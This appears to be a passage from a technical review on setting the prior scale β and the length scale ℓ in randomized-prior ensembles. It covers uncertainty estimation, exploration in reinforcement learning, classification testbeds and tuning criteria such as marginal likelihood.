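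A threshold set relative to familiar inputs avoids much of this problem. A threshold of twice the familiar variance is 0.1 at β = 1 and 2.08 at β = 10, and in both cases only the unfamiliar input's variance exceeds it. This doesn't work for error bars or Thompson sampling, which use the size of the disagreement directly.

On real data, v_seed is not negligible. Jain and Bates compared the disagreement of ordinary deep ensembles with a separate estimate of the uncertainty due to training randomness. One was about 90% as large as the other, and their correlation was about 0.95. If v_seed already ranks the inputs well, β can improve the ranking only slightly. For very wide networks with a prior of matching architecture, v_prior is proportional to v_seed, so β can't change the ranking.

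### β has no common unit

The same β can produce very different amounts of disagreement with different priors. For example, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) generates test problems from three families of random functions: Gaussian processes, piecewise constant functions and neural networks. At default settings, draws from one family might vary by ±0.3 and draws from another by ±5. If both were used as frozen priors with β = 1, one would be about 17 times as strong as the other. The framework multiplies the functions in each family by a constant, chosen separately for each dataset, so that a typical draw varies by about one unit.

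The paper also uses centring to prevent a constant offset from making up most of the variance. An offset in a frozen prior would be nearly useless, because the trainable network can cancel it at every input by changing a single output bias. A large β therefore doesn't help if it mostly scales an offset.

The units of the targets matter too. Changing rewards from euros to cents requires multiplying β by 100 to keep the same behaviour. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid retuning for each task by limiting the prior's output to between −1 and 1 and dividing the estimated reward value by a running measure of its spread. This let them give the exploration bonus a weight of 1 in every environment.

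### Too little and too much in exploration

On the chain task, Osband and colleagues tried a range of values for β, measured the longest chain the agent solved within 50,000 episodes with each value, and chose β = 10. On the cartpole task, agents with a small β soon learned to stay still and earned no reward. Agents with a large β took longer to unlearn their priors. Osband and colleagues expected these agents to succeed eventually, but the experiments did not show this.

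A small β fails because exploring incurs penalties. Suppose an unvisited state is ten cart movements away, with a penalty of 0.1 per movement. An ensemble member will head there only if its value estimate for that state exceeds 1. If the frozen network's outputs are normal with standard deviation 1, the probability of this is 0.04% at β = 0.3, 16% at β = 1 and 46% at β = 10. With 20 members, the chance that at least one heads there is about 1% at β = 0.3 and 97% at β = 1. Exploration can therefore begin quite abruptly as β grows.

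The harm from a large β grows more gradually. In the earlier bandit example, a member with anchor a predicts a/(n + 1) for an action that has given a reward of 0 in all n trials. If the alternative gives 0.5, a member with an anchor of 1.6 ranks the bad action lower after 3 trials. With every anchor ten times larger and the same ridge penalty, the corresponding member needs about 32 trials. If an agent has time for the extra trials, it is safer to choose β too large than too small. The case for a large β is weaker when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

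The scale also changed results on Montezuma's Revenge, but with three seeds per setting the curves are a poor guide to the best value.

### Tolerance in classification

Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the prior scale on testbed problems with 100 input dimensions. Performance depended on the scale, but was not very sensitive to it as long as it was roughly right. With small training sets, a scale of zero, equivalent to a seed ensemble, did little better than assigning both classes equal probability.

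Softmax may account for some of this tolerance. If the priors of two members shift the log-odds of a label by +β and −β, the standard deviation of their probabilities is 0.07 at β = 0.3 and 0.45 at β = 3, but it can't exceed 0.5 however large β is. Once the members are confident, a larger scale hardly changes their predictions.

"Roughly right" depended on information that users of real data lack. The six candidate scales were formulas in the temperature ρ, which controls the noise in the labels, and ran from 0.3/√ρ to 3/ρ. At ρ = 0.01 they covered 3 to 300, and at ρ = 0.5 only 0.4 to 6. The original testbed fixed the scale at 3/√ρ. (Osband and colleagues write this as 3/√β, because β stands for temperature in their appendix.)

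That formula doesn't exactly match the generated problems, whose logits are a random network's outputs divided by ρ. A matching prior would have a scale of 1/ρ.

| Temperature ρ | Scale in the testbed, 3/√ρ | Matching scale, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 2 |

The ensembles with priors still had much better joint scores, so getting the scale wrong by a factor of two or three evidently doesn't remove the benefit.

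Log scores also penalise too little variance more than too much. In linear regression, the KL divergence from the true posterior is 3.35 if the ensemble's variance in some direction is a tenth of the correct value, and 0.70 if it is ten times the correct value. Tuning by a log score therefore tends to favour a prior scale that is somewhat too large over one that is too small by the same factor.

### One setting for all problems

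Which ensemble looks best can depend on how wide a range of problems shares a single prior scale. On testbed problems with correct labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that bootstrapping helped ensembles with priors only when they used one setting for all problems.

The linear theory suggests why. If no noise is added to the targets, the best anchor variance grows with the number of observations, N. The testbed problems with 100 input dimensions have between 100 and 100,000 training points. If the prior and noise variances are equal, the best anchor standard deviation is about 31 times as large for 100,000 points as for 100, so no single value suits both. With noise added to the targets, the correct standard deviation is the same at every N. Bootstrapping plays a similar role in the classifiers, so it can partly replace tuning.

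The CIFAR-10 experiments fit this pattern. In the main comparison, which used ensembles of 100 members, every prior had a scale of 30. For ensembles of 10, Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the best scale from 1, 3, 10 and 30 for each training-set size, and bootstrapping added nothing. In a further test, they fixed the scale at 3 and gave 1% of the images random labels. Bootstrapping then clearly improved joint predictions, though it could worsen marginal predictions in small ensembles. They acknowledge that 3 may not have been the best scale. Because both the labels and the tuning changed, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

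An exploring agent uses a single β while its dataset grows from nothing to perhaps millions of observations, so its situation is more like using one setting for everything than tuning for each problem. Tuning for each problem may be more realistic for a practitioner, who usually has one dataset.

### The length scale

Raising β scales up the prior without adding bends. If a ReLU prior is nearly straight across a gap in the training data, it can be cancelled there at any scale, because a straight line can cancel 5x + 10 as easily as 0.5x + 1. In the decomposition, v_prior is then close to zero in the gap, so multiplying it by β² has little effect.

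With random Fourier priors, the length scale ℓ controls how much the prior functions bend. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured the coverage of DEVOTE with ℓ = 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The best value was 1 in PointMaze and 7.5 in Cheetah. In DeepSea, the curves were almost the same for every value.

They attribute the difference between PointMaze and Cheetah to a trade-off. The prior has to vary away from the data, or unfamiliar states won't stand out. It also has to be simple enough for the corrector network to learn it on states the agent has visited, or those states will keep looking new.

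The effect of the length scale ℓ depends on the number of inputs, as the covariance formula shows. Suppose each state or action variable has variance 1. The squared distance between two independent draws then averages twice the number of variables. PointMaze has four variables, so at that distance the correlation between the prior's values is 0.02 for ℓ = 1 and 0.93 for ℓ = 7.5. With the longer length scale, the prior is almost flat across the maze, and visiting one corridor cancels most of it in the others. Cheetah has 23 variables, and the correlations for the same two length scales are about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.66. The corrector therefore has to learn the prior separately in almost every region at ℓ = 1, while at ℓ = 7.5 experience in one region carries over to others.

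The values that Diaz-Bone and colleagues selected for the other tasks complicate this account:

| Environment | State and action variables | Selected ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 4 | 1 |
| Cheetah | 23 | 7.5 |
| PickAndPlace | 35 | 1 |
| AntMaze | 39 | 7.5 |

PickAndPlace has more variables than Cheetah but works best with the shortest length scale, so counting the variables is not a reliable way to choose ℓ. Perhaps many of the robot arm's variables move together or hardly change, which would make its states closer to one another than the number of variables suggests. Every selected value is at one end of the range tested, so the optimum could lie outside it. The same is true of the regression datasets, where the best AUROC came from ℓ = 0.25, the shortest of the five values tested.

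DeepSea is insensitive to the length scale ℓ because its encoding gives each cell its own input, which puts every pair of cells the same distance apart (√2). After the agent has visited many cells, the prior's remaining standard deviation in every unvisited cell is about 0.80 for ℓ = 1 and 0.13 for ℓ = 7.5, and it is near zero in visited cells. The length scale changes the size of the novelty signal but not its pattern, and the size matters little because there is no reward to weigh against novelty.

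In ordinary temporal-difference learning, β and ℓ also interact, because changes in the prior from one step to the next act as noise in the reward. If consecutive inputs are a short distance d apart and γ is close to 1, the standard deviation of this noise is about βd/ℓ, so halving the length scale ℓ increases the noise as much as doubling β. In the tests with a frozen cheetah policy, Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried length scales from 0.5 to 10. Even their separated loss improved both uncertainty measures only at ℓ = 2.5 and above.

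The best length scale also depends on the purpose. On the regression datasets, increasing ℓ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the mean AUROC but slightly raised the mean correlation with error, from 0.176 to 0.191.

### Did the plain ensembles get equal tuning?

Ensembles with priors have more hyperparameters, so researchers usually try more versions of them. On the testbed, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried five weight-decay values for the seed ensemble. For the ensemble with priors, they combined the same five values with six prior scales, making 30 versions. If all versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best of 30 would beat the best of five by about 0.9 standard deviations of that noise on average. This luck could produce a narrow win, but probably not the large gaps in joint scores.

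Osband and colleagues tuned the seed ensemble more fairly in the original testbed. They tried 70 combinations of ensemble size and weight decay for it, with a wider range of weight decay than they used for the ensemble with priors. They tried 150 combinations for the ensemble with priors because they also varied the type of bootstrapping, but they kept its prior scale fixed. On CIFAR-10, the tuning if anything favoured the seed ensemble, because the other ensembles had to use the same weight decay as it did.

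For the chain, Osband and colleagues list tuned values for every method except the bootstrapped ensemble without priors. This ensemble is the β = 0 case of the ensemble with priors, which they did tune, so the omission matters less.

A more serious imbalance is that none of these searches varied α, the spread of the starting weights, which is the seed ensembles' own scale. In Young's linear model, α had to match the true prior. Because β was tuned and α was not, the comparison partly measures the effect of tuning.

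Users of additive priors can reply that being able to adjust the scale without disturbing training is an advantage. But these comparisons do not test how much of the measured benefit a seed ensemble could recover by raising α as far as training allows.

The exploration results of Diaz-Bone and colleagues have a similar weakness. They chose DEVOTE's length scale ℓ separately for each environment, in a preliminary sweep that measured exploration performance, while the baselines used common settings and ReLU priors. Since ℓ strongly affected coverage in PointMaze and Cheetah, some of DEVOTE's lead in those environments may come from this choice. The choice can't explain its lead in DeepSea, where ℓ made almost no difference.

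### Choosing β without unfamiliar data

Ordinary validation data can rule out a β that is far too large but give little reason to avoid one that is too small. If the squared error averages 0.04 on the familiar input in the table and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one, β = 0 has the best log-likelihood on the familiar input. There, β = 1 is worse by only 0.012 nats and β = 10 by 1.15. On the unfamiliar input, β = 1 is better than β = 0 by 6.4 nats. Someone who saw only the familiar input would therefore choose β = 0 and get the ranking wrong.

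Joint scores are more informative, at least when data are scarce. Osband and colleagues chose settings by adding the score for one input to a tenth of the score for ten inputs. The single-input scores of the two ensembles differ by 0.001, so the ten-input score decides between them. This works without special OOD data because most test inputs are still unfamiliar after a few training points. With plentiful data, the score again depends mainly on familiar inputs, and the scale it favors may not suit unfamiliar ones. In the hospital experiment of Mittal and colleagues, the scale with the best joint score on familiar patients was at most a tenth of the best scale for unfamiliar patients.

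One way around this is to choose β on a small subsample and then train on the full dataset. According to the linear theory, this is sound for ensembles trained with target noise, but without the noise, the chosen β may not suit the full dataset.

Holding out a whole region comes closer to the real problem. The middle-third splits that Diaz-Bone and colleagues used for testing could serve for tuning as well. AUROC on the gap is a reasonable criterion for ℓ but a poor one for β, because it levels off. To set β, a user can match the variance in the gap to the squared error there:

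β² = (mean squared error − v_seed) / v_prior

With the numbers above, this gives β² = (0.5 − 0.03)/0.5 = 0.94, or β ≈ 0.97. If the decomposition holds, two training runs, one with β = 0 and one with β = 1, are enough to estimate both variances. The result applies to gaps of that kind and may not hold for inputs further from the data.

Marginal likelihood uses the training data alone. It is the probability that the prior, before any training, assigns to the observed targets. For a Gaussian process with covariance matrix β²K between the training inputs and noise variance σ², its logarithm is

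−½ yᵀ(β²K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(β²K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term favours a β large enough to explain the targets, and the second penalises a β larger than necessary. The same formula can compare length scales, since K depends on them. A finite neural ensemble has no such simple formula, though the wide-network kernels offer an approximation.

This criterion assumes that the function varies as much outside the data as inside. Young tested a case where this assumption fails, using two Gaussian processes that were identical on the training region, from −3 to 3, but had different amplitudes beyond it. Every training set is equally probable under both, so comparing marginal likelihoods can't identify the right one. At x = 4, the uncertainty due to not knowing which process was right rose slightly, from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. When the two processes instead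 had variances of 1 and 4 everywhere, training data helped identify the right one, and the fall in uncertainty was statistically significant in all ten runs.

In such cases, labels from the unfamiliar region are far more useful than more labels from the training region. In Young's simplest example, adding labels inside the training region doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all, however many there are, but a single label from outside removes it completely. A few labelled scans from a new machine may therefore be more useful for setting β than thousands from the old one.

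None of these criteria work for exploration with rare rewards. If every reward so far is 0, the marginal likelihood is highest at β = 0, since a prior that predicts 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. Held-out rewards are also 0, so a withheld region or a joint score also selects β = 0, and the agent stops exploring. The scale has to be set from knowledge of the task, such as how large a reward could be and how much the agent would lose by looking for one.
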